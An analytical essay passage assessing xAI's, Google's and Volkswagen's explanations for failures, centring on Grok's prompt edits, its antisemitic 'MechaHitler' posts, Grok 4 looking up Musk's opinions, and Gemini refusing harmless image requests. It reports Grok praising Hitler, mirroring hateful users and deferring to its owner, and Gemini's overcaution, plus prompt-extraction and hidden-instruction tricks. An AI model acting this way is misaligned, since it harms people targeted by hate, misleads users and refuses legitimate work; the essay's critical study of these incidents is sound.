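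Both edits also worked against xAI's stated purpose and its commercial interest. A chatbot that its owner advertises as truth-seeking looks absurd when it ignores a class of sources because of whom they criticise. The May replies were too irrelevant to persuade anyone, and they gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a chance to mock a competitor. The February line didn't permanently stop Grok from criticising its owner either. When Nolan questioned it for her article, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation", though it added that he wasn't the leading figure in some grand scheme.

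The case against xAI starts from the content of the edits. The first protected the company's owner and his political ally from criticism, and the second promoted a claim the owner often spreads. An employee with purely private motives could have made Grok say almost anything. Still, the public hears only about edits that cause a scandal, which limits how much two edits that favor the owner can prove.

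Events after February are more troubling for xAI. The Decoder describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. Grok's answers had also become more cautious on climate change and on Trump's approach to democracy. The Decoder suspects that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. When somebody called for more transparency about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

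If xAI deliberately trained Grok to do what the employee had tried to make it do through the prompt, then xAI shared the employee's purpose, and its account of a newcomer who hadn't absorbed the culture would be misleading. But The Decoder only infers this from Grok's answers. An update that made Grok more careful in general could also have softened its remarks about Musk, and its caution about climate change fits that explanation quite well.

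On balance, the February account is believable about who typed the line, but it doesn't convincingly show that xAI objected to the line's purpose. The May account contains too little information to judge motive.

### Google's Street View engineer

Companies were blaming lone engineers long before chatbots, and in some cases investigators have been able to examine the claim. In one case, the cars Google used to photograph streets for Street View also logged the WiFi networks they passed. On April 27, 2010, after a German data protection authority complained, Google's privacy counsel Peter Fleischer said the cars recorded only the networks' names and hardware addresses.

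Weeks later the company admitted that it had also been recording *payload data*, the content people send over a network. "Quite simply, it was a mistake," Google wrote in a blog post. An engineer had written the code in 2006 for an experimental project. Google at first said it had typically collected only fragments, but later conceded it had captured entire emails and passwords. The Register's *Google's WiFi snoop* (2010) says Fleischer undoubtedly believed his own earlier denial.

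The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated for about eighteen months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, the FCC found that the engineer had indeed written the code on his own initiative, as a side project, but had told two other engineers, including a senior manager, that he was collecting payload data. In October 2006 he also gave the entire Street View team a document that described his plan.

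According to an FCC passage that Computerwoche quotes, one engineer then checked the code line by line for bugs, another modified it, and five installed it in the cars. All the managers and staff who had worked on the project said they hadn't known about the payload data. Several managers said they had never read the document, and one said he had approved it before the engineer wrote it.

This record contradicts the claim that the Google engineer acted without his colleagues' knowledge, because they knew or at least had every chance to know. The claim that he broke an enforced rule also fails, since members of the team told the FCC that engineers could change the software without project managers' approval. De Kraker raised the same possibility about xAI. The Google engineer's motive wasn't private either, since he wanted to find out whether the data might be useful in the company's other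 products. He dropped the idea when a colleague from the search team told him the data had no value.

Whether the engineer's superiors had encouraged him remained unsettled. He invoked his constitutional right not to testify, and Consumer Watchdog quotes the FCC as acknowledging that this left "significant factual questions" open. The FCC found no clear precedent for applying the relevant law to WiFi, but it fined Google $25,000 for obstructing its investigation.

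EPIC (2012), a privacy campaign group, read the report as proof that Google had intentionally intercepted the data for business purposes. That is true of the engineer but goes too far for the company, since nothing in the published findings shows that its leaders wanted the data. The Laboratorium's *Google's Wardriving* (2012), a legal commentary on the affair, is more persuasive. The engineer had thought about privacy more carefully than most programmers do and had listed a discussion with a company lawyer among his tasks, but nobody made sure it took place. On this view, the managers failed at their jobs, which is a serious criticism but doesn't accuse them of setting out to spy on people.

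Three kinds of evidence decided the matter: the design document, the history of who had handled the code, and an email in which the engineer openly discussed his review of payload data with a senior manager. The FCC accused Google of withholding the email. Google already had all of this evidence when it told the public about one engineer's mistake.

### Volkswagen's software engineers

Volkswagen's claim failed more completely. The company had equipped its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

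On October 8, 2015, Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, testified under oath about the company's emissions-cheating software to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. CNNMoney's *VW chief* (2015) quotes him as saying that it "was not a corporate decision" but the work of "a couple of software engineers who put this in for whatever reason". Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas, couldn't believe that nobody in the management of such a well-run company had known. Reuters' *10 senior managers suspended after internal investigation* covered the same testimony, and the suspensions were already hard to reconcile with Horn's claim that a couple of engineers were responsible.

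Barton had good reason for doubt, as the opening statements in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016) show. An estimated 11 million vehicles from several model lines had the software, which stayed in place through later generations of the engine. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests showing far higher emissions than the official tests had found. Volkswagen offered regulators technical explanations and then recalled nearly half a million cars, which still exceeded the limits after the recall. It confessed only when the federal and Californian authorities refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Two engineers acting alone could not easily have kept a deception going across that many products and through more than a year of questions from regulators.

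In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced the plea together with a grand jury's indictment of six Volkswagen executives and employees. According to BNN Bloomberg (2017), the company admitted that six supervisors had agreed between 2006 and 2016 to mislead regulators and customers. The Justice Department said Volkswagen officials had told engineers in 2012 to destroy a document that described the cheating.

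So people above the engineers had taken part, and the purpose, selling diesel cars that couldn't otherwise pass the test, was plainly the company's own. A criminal investigation and the company's admissions established this. Horn may not have lied, since he had limited his answer to "my best knowledge today" and the people who knew more had good reason to keep it from him.

### How far the comparisons apply to xAI

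Fleischer and Horn may each have believed the false account they gave the public. Babuschkin could likewise have been honest but wrong when he said that nobody had approved the February line. Whether a spokesperson seems truthful is therefore a poor way to judge this kind of explanation.

The two precedents don't show that xAI's explanation is false. Volkswagen's scheme lasted about a decade and Google's recording at least two years, so many colleagues had time to find out. The May edit apparently lasted for hours, and a single person can easily keep a secret for that long. The precedents are also a skewed sample, because investigators and journalists focus mostly on claims that look suspicious. A company that truthfully blames one employee and proves it rarely becomes a famous case.

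The precedents are more useful for showing what evidence would settle the question. In both, investigators relied on records that people inside the company had made before the scandal. xAI very probably has similar records. It was able to time the May edit to within minutes, which suggests that it has a log, and a log would normally identify the account that made the change. xAI also knows who had permission to edit the prompt, and it could find out whether anyone discussed South Africa with that person in the days before the edit. An independent reviewer could examine all of this without publishing the employee's name.

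The GitHub page lets outsiders read later prompts, but it doesn't show who asked for the May 14 edit. Outsiders can reasonably believe that one person made each edit, but they have little basis for deciding whether that person defied the leadership's wishes or tried to anticipate them.

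## When old instructions are said to have returned by accident

xAI's third explanation of 2025 involved no employee acting without permission. After Grok praised Hitler on X in July, the company said that a software update had accidentally put discarded instructions back into the chatbot's prompt. xAI gave far more detail than it had in February or May. It printed the instructions and picked out the lines it held responsible, so outsiders can compare the account with what Grok did.

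### From Musk's complaints to the apology

In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". On June 21 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use to train Grok. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found falsehoods among the replies, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. It isn't clear whether xAI trained Grok on any of them.

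On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice the difference. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that xAI added new lines to Grok's published system prompt at 7:01 PM Eastern time that Sunday. The lines instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

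The update that xAI later blamed took effect around 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7. By then a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". A user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot. According to Maginative (2025), Grok named Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When users asked which historical figure could best deal with such "anti-white hate", Grok chose Hitler, and when they asked why, it recommended camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

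Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust", other users getting it to write violent rape stories, and Grok's tirades in several languages. Turkey blocked some access to Grok after it insulted President Erdogan.

xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM Pacific time, some sixteen hours after the update. That evening it deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. (Neumann, Pi and Singh date this edit to July 9, presumably because they used a different time zone.) The apology appeared in the night of July 11 to 12.

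xAI and Musk also offered other explanations. In a July 8 statement on Grok's account, xAI spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". On July 9 Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In its apology, xAI blamed old code, and on the same day Musk blamed the foundation model, the large general model underneath the chatbot. A company can change its mind while investigating, and several causes can operate at once, but only the apology included any technical detail.

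### xAI's account of the cause

xAI published the apology through the Grok account, which makes it look like something the chatbot wrote. Maginative judged it to be an official company statement. Hadas Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, also treated it as the company's own.

When someone tags Grok on X, software combines the post, the surrounding thread and xAI's instructions into one text and sends it to the model. According to xAI, an update to code *upstream* of the bot, meaning code that runs earlier in this process, added a block of *deprecated* instructions to this text. Programmers call code or text deprecated when something newer has replaced it but nobody has removed it yet.

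The block held eleven instructions. Some were rules for replies, such as leaving out links and answering in the language of the post. Others defined Grok's character as "extremely skeptical" and "maximally based", which is internet slang for speaking one's mind whatever others think.

xAI says that before a release it tests the model alone and then the complete bot, including how its prompt handles the kinds of people who post on X. The upstream change evidently slipped past these tests. A commenter in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* drew the natural inference that xAI may be putting software into use that differs from the software it tested.

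xAI then looked for the cause by *ablation*, which means removing parts of a system to see which of them matter. With a prompt, a tester can show the model the same posts again and again, each time with a different line missing. If the hateful replies become rarer when one line is missing, that line was contributing. xAI reported three such lines, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
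- Grok should take in a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its answer.
- Grok should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already says.

xAI also listed three effects: Grok had ignored its "core values" in order to be engaging, had reinforced leanings users had already shown, and had prioritized fitting in with earlier posts over answering responsibly. xAI linked only the third effect to a particular line, the one about tone, so any explanation of how the other two lines caused harm is partly guesswork.

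The tone instruction is the easiest to understand. A chatbot normally answers a hateful post in its own even manner, but an instruction to reflect the post's tone pushes it towards answering hatefully. On X the effect can build up, because Grok reads its earlier replies in a thread before writing the next one. A slightly nasty reply encourages a nastier question, leaving Grok with both to match. This explains how far the neo-Nazi accounts could push it, and it explains the rape stories much better than permission to be politically incorrect would.

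The instruction to be human and engaging discouraged what a chatbot would usually do with an ugly post, such as summarising it neutrally or adding a disclaimer. Grok also wasn't supposed to repeat the post, so it had to say something new. In a thread full of hints about somebody's surname, the obvious thing to say was what everyone was hinting at.

Of the three lines, only the one about offending people has political content. It describes a person who enjoys upsetting the politically correct, and some people who describe themselves that way also say bigoted things. If a model takes on a whole character from one trait, the line could have made bigotry more likely even in threads that contained none.

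The Steinberg exchange only partly fits the claim that Grok was echoing its users. In the later steps, users asked leading questions and Grok went along with them. But the user who started the exchange had asked only who was in the picture, and Grok brought up the surname itself. Echoing also wouldn't explain remarks that no user prompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) says that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, and The Decoder mentions antisemitic comments in threads with no clear cue for them.

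Perhaps somebody had prompted Grok's remarks. In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that messages to Grok can contain instructions invisible to readers, so a screenshot may leave out what prompted a reply. A post written under a Jewish name to enrage people had probably also attracted antisemitic replies, which Grok could have echoed. The apparently unprompted remarks therefore weaken the part of xAI's account that blames echoing, but they don't refute it.

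### The published line and the returned lines

On July 8 Grok was apparently working under two sets of instructions that dealt with political correctness, and people often treat them as one. Czopek, writing on July 10, linked the posts to the published line, as almost anyone would have, because xAI hadn't yet revealed the other set.

| | Published line | Returned lines |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Don't fear offending the politically correct; reflect the post's tone; be human and engaging |
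| Dates | July 6 to 8, in the public file | About 11 PM on July 7 to 3:13 PM on July 8, Pacific time |
| How it got there | xAI added it on purpose | A code update attached it by accident, according to xAI |
| Blamed by xAI for the posts | No | Yes |

xAI's conduct suggests that it really did believe the published line was innocent. It deleted the line on the evening of July 8, soon after shutting down the bot. After the investigation it put a version back, this time requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder reports. Had xAI thought that this line made Grok praise Hitler, restoring it within days would have been an extraordinary risk.

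However, the experiments may not have ruled out the published line as a cause. If Grok turned hateful only when it had both permission to be politically incorrect and an instruction to mirror the user's tone, removing either would have stopped the hateful replies. A tester who removed only the returned lines would have blamed them and learned nothing about the published one. xAI didn't say which lines it held constant or give figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. Its results, if accurate, show that the three returned lines contributed, but not that they would have been enough without the published line.

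Grok also showed signs of trouble before the returned lines could have had any effect. Mowshowitz describes a holiday-weekend reply in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Another user said at the time that the published prompts hadn't changed. If that was right, neither set of instructions explains the answer, and something else in the July 4 upgrade probably does.

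Mowshowitz also describes an exchange in which a user asked Grok whether a particular group was behind Hollywood's "subversive themes". Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. He places this before the worst of the posts but gives no date. If it happened before 11 PM on July 7, Grok was already giving antisemitic answers to leading questions without the deprecated text. Praising Hitler is much worse, so the update could still have made Grok's behavior far more extreme, but xAI's sixteen-hour window would then cover only the worst part of the failure.

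### Whether a few lines could have done it

Before xAI apologized, Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't believe the published line alone could have caused the posts. He was "very confident" that adding it to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini wouldn't have produced similar posts.

This doesn't directly contradict xAI's account, though people sometimes cite it as an objection. xAI agrees that the published line was not the cause and blames different text, which Mowshowitz hadn't seen. The returned lines look more dangerous than the published one, because they told Grok what sort of character to be and to copy the manner of whoever was talking to it, while the published line was about which claims Grok may make and required evidence for them.

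Mowshowitz's comparison with other chatbots is still the right way to find out how much Grok's own training contributed, but he relied on his experience and reported no test. Nobody else appears to have published one either, though xAI's disclosure lets anyone try a rough version by pasting the eleven instructions into another company's model. An exact replication would be harder because it would require the rest of Grok's prompt, the original threads with any hidden text, and a version of Grok that xAI has since withdrawn.

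Other people suspected causes that xAI barely addressed in its statement. Wyatt Walls, the user who had exposed Grok's February prompt, noted that xAI had made a much larger change two days before the posts, removing lines that told Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. This matters to the July 8 failure because Grok reads X posts while composing its answers. If removing those lines made Grok rely more on X posts, the later instruction to reflect their tone would have increased their influence further. xAI did say that the deprecated code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", but it didn't mention having removed a warning about such posts.

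Walls also read Musk's posts as a sign that xAI had been fine-tuning Grok, and Mowshowitz, lacking a better explanation, considered this the most likely one. It is plausible because Musk had asked for politically incorrect facts to train on, and xAI talked about improving the training in its first statement.

Training can't easily explain how sudden the change was, though. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that even if the posts Grok trains on had grown more hateful as X relaxed its moderation, such a slow drift wouldn't make a chatbot so antisemitic after a single update. Fine-tuning can work much faster, but it would normally affect a model wherever people use it. According to Mowshowitz, all reports at the time indicated that only the public account had gone wrong, while the Grok that people used privately behaved as before. xAI also said no other service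 was affected.

The best evidence for xAI's account is that the public Grok bot went wrong and the other Grok didn't, which comes close to a natural experiment. If both ran on the same model, something in the public bot's configuration set off the failure. xAI never showed that they did, and companies do run different versions in different places. Even so, a difference in instructions explains the contrast more simply than a change in training does.

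xAI was probably right, then, that the returned lines triggered the worst of the posts. It is much less clear that Grok would have behaved well without them, or that they would have had the same effect on a different model.

### Musk blames the foundation model

xAI's apology said that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model", in words that The Blaze also quotes. On the day it appeared, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a ridiculously left-wing chatbot and "mechahitler". He had spent several hours trying to fix this through the system prompt, he said, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The next version of the foundation model would be much better.

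The two statements can both be true if xAI meant only that the update hadn't changed the model, since a faulty sentence in a prompt is separate from the model itself. But most readers would have taken "independent" to mean that the model was sound, while Musk, who owns the company, was saying that it wasn't.

There are reasons to discount his remark somewhat. He was promoting the next model, and a day later he complained that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing text and very little from the middle, which lets him blame the people who wrote the training material. He may also have been talking about Grok's politics in general rather than specifically about the events of July 8.

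Even so, other observers had reached a similar view. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that a prompt can push a model to the right but can't undo the worldview it learned in training, and that the result is a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". A small change in its instructions might well swing such a model from one extreme to the other. If Musk and Roon are right, the returned lines triggered an existing weakness, and xAI can't attribute the whole failure to them.

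This matters for blame because a model's weaknesses remain after its prompt is fixed. xAI could delete the returned lines in minutes, but it had chosen to release this model to millions of people on X, and according to Musk, the prompt couldn't make it behave reliably.

### Who wrote the deprecated text

All of this concerns how the instructions got back into the prompt and what they did there. xAI has not explained who wrote them, when, or why it stopped using them. Presumably, someone at xAI decided that Grok should be "maximally based" and unafraid to offend the politically correct, and wrote instructions saying so. They didn't come from a hacker or from the model.

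The deprecated text may have been written deliberately and returned by accident. If a newspaper's computer reprints an old editorial by mistake, the editorial still shows what the editors thought when it first ran. The argument from accident works only if nobody in authority ever chose the setting. Perhaps nobody chose it for July 8, but somebody very likely chose it for an earlier date.

How much this proves depends partly on whether the text was ever used or only drafted. At least some of it seems to have been used. Fortune (2025) reports that the May prompt contained a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the deprecated block contains almost the same warning. The May prompt was public. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes xAI's release of its instructions for the feature that answers users who tag Grok, which is also the feature that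 failed in July.

The origin of the line about offending people is less clear. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for it in the record of xAI's published prompts and didn't find it. The record begins only in May 2025, so the line may be older. xAI may instead have kept some of its instructions out of the public file, despite its promise that month to publish them. The line may also have been only a draft, though "deprecated" usually implies that something was once in service. In any case, Grok spent sixteen hours following instructions that the public couldn't see. Willison thought the line's absence from the record showed that xAI should publish new prompts automatically instead of by hand.

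The line also fits what xAI and Musk were openly trying to build. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a reprint of reporting from February 2025, describes a project on "political neutrality" that xAI had begun in late 2024. Its workers were to make Grok watch for creeping political correctness and keep it from being overly cautious on subjects that might offend people. Max Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* traces the idea to December 2022, when Musk told Sam Altman that training AI to be "woke" was "deadly". Read thinks that for Musk, being funny, truthful and willing to offend are close to the same thing. An employee who wrote the offending line would have been following a well-known company policy, so the line is quite different from an edit that someone sneaks past review.

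### Whether discarding the text means rejecting it

xAI has a good reply to this. Companies throw out drafts and old instructions because they have decided against them. If a firm once had a bad rule and replaced it, the replacement is the better guide to its current aims, and it would be unfair to judge the firm by the contents of its bin.

The strength of the reply depends on why xAI dropped the text. The company may have disliked the attitude, but engineers also rewrite prompts because a new model responds better to different wording or because the old text was too long. A rewrite for those reasons doesn't show whether the company still wants the same thing. Without xAI's reasons, the best available evidence is the replacement text.

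xAI reworded its warning about mainstream media and made it stronger. The company had told Grok in the May prompt not to defer to the media automatically, but in the July 6 prompt it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. One person Fortune interviewed called the July prompt more aggressive than what came before.

The change to the instruction on political correctness was more of a real improvement. "Not afraid to offend" describes an attitude and sets no limit on what Grok may say, whereas the July 6 line allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, and the version after the apology asked for empirical evidence. Somebody at xAI may have seen that an instruction to follow the evidence invites less abuse than an instruction to be offensive, and that deserves some credit. But xAI still wanted Grok to be willing to say politically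 incorrect things. It said so publicly the day before the old text came back, and again within days of the apology.

The reply therefore rebuts the claim that the deprecated lines were xAI's policy in July 2025, but it doesn't show that xAI had given up the aim behind the political line. The lines about matching the user's tone and being engaging aren't political, and any company that wanted people to enjoy its chatbot might have written them. If xAI's experiments were right, a good part of the damage came from an ordinary wish to please users, which had also caused problems for OpenAI that April.

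The old text also does not show that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. James Medlock, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, called the episode a success at *alignment*, the task of making an AI system do what its makers intend, "given Elon's posts". Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* comes close to saying the same, describing Musk as tweaking Grok until it presented itself as MechaHitler. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought this too cynical. He argued that the posts made Musk's campaign against "woke" AI look bad and alienated powerful people, and that X quickly took away Grok's ability to post.

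Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky, but added that what Musk did intend was probably something he would consider "rather vile". They are right that Musk didn't want the bot to praise Hitler, since he had nothing to gain from the posts and xAI pulled the bot within a day. But xAI could still have wanted a chatbot that offends the politically correct, and the deprecated text, together with the line xAI published that same week, is good evidence that it did.

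## When an intended correction goes too far

Google executives said Gemini produced its February 2024 pictures because the company had tried to correct a real problem and overcorrected. Google never blamed a rogue employee or leftover text. It acknowledged choosing the goal, but not the result. xAI gave a similar explanation in July 2025, after users found Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions when they had asked for its own.

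### What Gemini drew

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024. The problem became widely known when an X user posted about asking for pictures of Australian, American, British and German women. 9to5Google reported that all four requests produced women with darker skin. Google's Jack Krawczyk replied that such pictures weren't incorrect. Pictures of historical subjects were harder to defend. Besides the Black Founding Fathers, Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) lists a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Gemini also often failed to fulfil requests for pictures of white people. DiResta recalls that users who explicitly asked for white Founding Fathers or male popes still got a varied set.

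Something was evidently changing the requests before they reached the image model. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) shows how this works in a rival product, OpenAI's DALL·E 3. A language model expands the user's few words into a long description, which the image model then draws from. When Baum and Villasenor typed "a group of rich people", the description began with "a diverse group". When they typed only "rich people", the description did not include the word "diverse", and the pictures generally lacked ethnic diversity.

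Developers add such words because image models are already strongly skewed. The Australian Academy of the Humanities reports that the earlier DALL·E 2 drew white men 97 percent of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a correction for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction.

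Google did much the same with Gemini. About two weeks before the company paused Gemini's image generation, an AI specialist named Peter Gostev published a way to make Gemini reveal its rewritten requests, and he saw that Google was adding the names of ethnic groups, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. Solana's article *Google's Culture of Fear*, which is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, gives more detail from unnamed employees. They said Gemini passed each request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. Google had trained that model on examples that another model produced from a diversity text several pages long. A request for an auto mechanic might become requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman and a Native American man.

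None of those mechanics is white. Whoever designed the rewriting may have assumed that the image model would show white people by default, so the rewriter needed to name only other groups. If every picture in a batch then goes through the rewriter, the batch includes no white people.

### Google's explanation

Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave the official account on February 23 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Gemini's users come from all over the world, so a person who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. He named two faults. The adjustment that varied the people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had over time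 become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. "This wasn't what we intended," he wrote.

Misapplied variety explains the soldiers and the Founding Fathers well, but Raghavan is much less convincing when he uses excess caution to explain why Gemini refused requests for images of white people. Google had wanted the tool to be careful about violence, sexual images and real people, but he doesn't say how that led it to treat an ordinary request for a white person as sensitive. He also never mentions rewritten requests, although they are the most likely cause of the historical errors.

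Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called the variety a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some responses had shown bias and that this was "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch procedures, evaluations and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a product fail.

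Google's co-founder Sergey Brin went further, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*. He blamed the picture failure mostly on "not thorough testing". He also said Google didn't know why Gemini "leans left in many cases", but that it wasn't deliberate. He added that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply would find far-left answers there too.

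### A botched repair or a company's outlook

Companies with different politics from Google's produced the same kind of pictures, which suggests that Google's politics weren't the cause. On March 1, when Google's embarrassment had already been widely reported, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) found that Meta's image tool was drawing Black popes and diverse Founding Fathers. A request for people in American colonial times produced a group of Asian women, and one for professional American football players produced only women.

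When Albergotti (2024) tested Adobe's tool for *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, it produced images of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. Adobe had trained the tool on stock and licensed images, which were very different from Google's training data, and Albergotti notes that the company had never been a centre of employee activism. He blames the technology, which has trouble telling when designers want variety and when they want historical accuracy.

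The comparison is good evidence that a blunt correction produces absurd pictures at almost any company that tries it. It is weaker evidence about the goal, because all three companies had chosen to correct in the same direction.

Gemini's written answers gave Google's critics a stronger argument. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that Gemini wouldn't help promote meat or write a brief for fossil fuels. Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it said this was hard to determine. Rewritten image requests can't explain these answers. Thompson saw one consistent viewpoint in them and traced it to a culture in which some employees used Google's power to pursue a political program. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) reports a similar account from several former employees.

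But the written answers need the same comparison as the pictures. Brin said other companies' models also lean left. If he is right, much of the slant could come from text that every developer trains on. It could then have appeared without anyone at Google intending it, although someone there could have noticed it.

Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) suggests that nobody spoke up because Google's culture discouraged employees from making politically incorrect observations. On this view, the company's political outlook mattered mainly because it kept people quiet. Solana's sources, however, say that somebody did warn the Gemini team before the launch about what they called "overdiversification". Fear may still have silenced most people, but if the sources are right, Google can hardly have been unaware of the problem.

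Insiders give nearly opposite accounts of Google. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a source says that concern about fairness and bias gave way in the rush to answer ChatGPT, and that risk reviews began to focus on harm to the business instead of harm to users. Solana quotes a source who says his colleagues spent about half their engineering hours on diversity. Both sources are anonymous, and each told a story that suited the outlet. Google is very large, so they may have worked on different teams.

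The evidence that this was a failed correction is stronger than the evidence that it was a political project. But the correction went in a particular direction, and Google's critics are right that its executives spoke as if that direction needed no explanation.

### Grok 4 searches for its owner's opinion

Willison reproduced one of Grok 4's searches for Musk's views and published the result in *Grok* (2025). He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Its reasoning log included statements that it had no personal opinions and that the question was controversial. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel".

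Willison did not think a hidden instruction caused the behavior, because Grok readily repeated its system prompt, and neither that prompt nor the description of its search tool mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok had been told that xAI built it, could identify Musk as xAI's owner, and so often checked Musk's views when asked for its opinion.

xAI later gave practically the same explanation. As an AI the model has no opinion, the company said, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

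Two further observations support this account. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of arguments, with no visible search for Musk's views. That question doesn't ask for Grok's own opinion, so Grok had no need to substitute Musk's. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine", which would be unlikely if Grok had a firm rule to follow Musk. Each observation comes from a single run, and Grok's behavior varies between runs, so they make the explanation more likely but don't prove it.

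A behaviour like this can appear without anyone writing an instruction for it. xAI told the model who had built it, gave it a tool that can retrieve one person's posts, and told it to search when a question was controversial. Musk's public campaign against "woke" AI, which The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* also mentions, contributed too. A model trained on text about the campaign has good grounds for predicting that Grok's opinions will resemble Musk's. Another company could use the same design and see little of this behaviour, because few owners post so much about politics on the site their chatbot searches.

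Training may have contributed more than xAI said. If its staff had rewarded answers that Musk would like, the model might have run the same searches. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok searched for his views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment but not on the best type of mango. This pattern fits either explanation. xAI had published no technical document on the model's training at that point, so outsiders couldn't tell how much training had contributed.

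By July 13, xAI had made its first repair, a note in the prompt that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Two days later it added the instruction to use "independent analysis" rather than rely on its own or Musk's stated beliefs. Willison also found a separate instruction telling Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity and preferences and to avoid searching for information about them. xAI soon extended that instruction to cases where users asked for such a search.

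A company that wanted its chatbot to defer to Musk would be unlikely to publish an instruction telling it not to. But xAI acted only after users had exposed the searches, and such an instruction can stop visible searches without removing any leaning the chatbot acquired in training.

### A chosen aim and an unchosen result

Google deliberately varied the people in its generated images, but there is no good evidence that anyone there meant to depict a Nazi soldier as Black. xAI chose to build a chatbot that searches X and takes on contested questions, and Musk chose to advertise it as an alternative to "woke" competitors. Again, there is no good evidence that anyone at xAI meant Grok to look up Musk's views before answering.

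An overcorrection is good evidence of the direction in which a developer wanted to change a model, but poor evidence that the developer wanted the result. A random fault in Gemini would have produced too many white people in some pictures and too few in others. Its best-known errors all showed too few, which is what one would expect if somebody had been pushing the model in that direction.

But the direction of the correction doesn't show the motive. Raghavan's explanation is that customers around the world want to see people like themselves. Thompson's most generous guess was that Google was afraid of criticism, and his less generous one was political conviction. Any of these motives could have led a company to adopt the same rewriting instructions.

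The overshoot also doesn't show that Google welcomed the extreme pictures, since a blunt tool would produce them whether or not the company liked them. The pictures of Nazi soldiers did nothing for diversity, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the affair set off a $90 billion fall in the value of Google's parent company. Solana writes that the team regarded Black and Asian Nazis as an insult to people of colour, but didn't see the absence of white people from other pictures as the real problem. If he's right, nobody on the team wanted the pictures of soldiers, but some may have found the absence of white people tolerable. Critics who treat all the pictures as a single result miss this difference.

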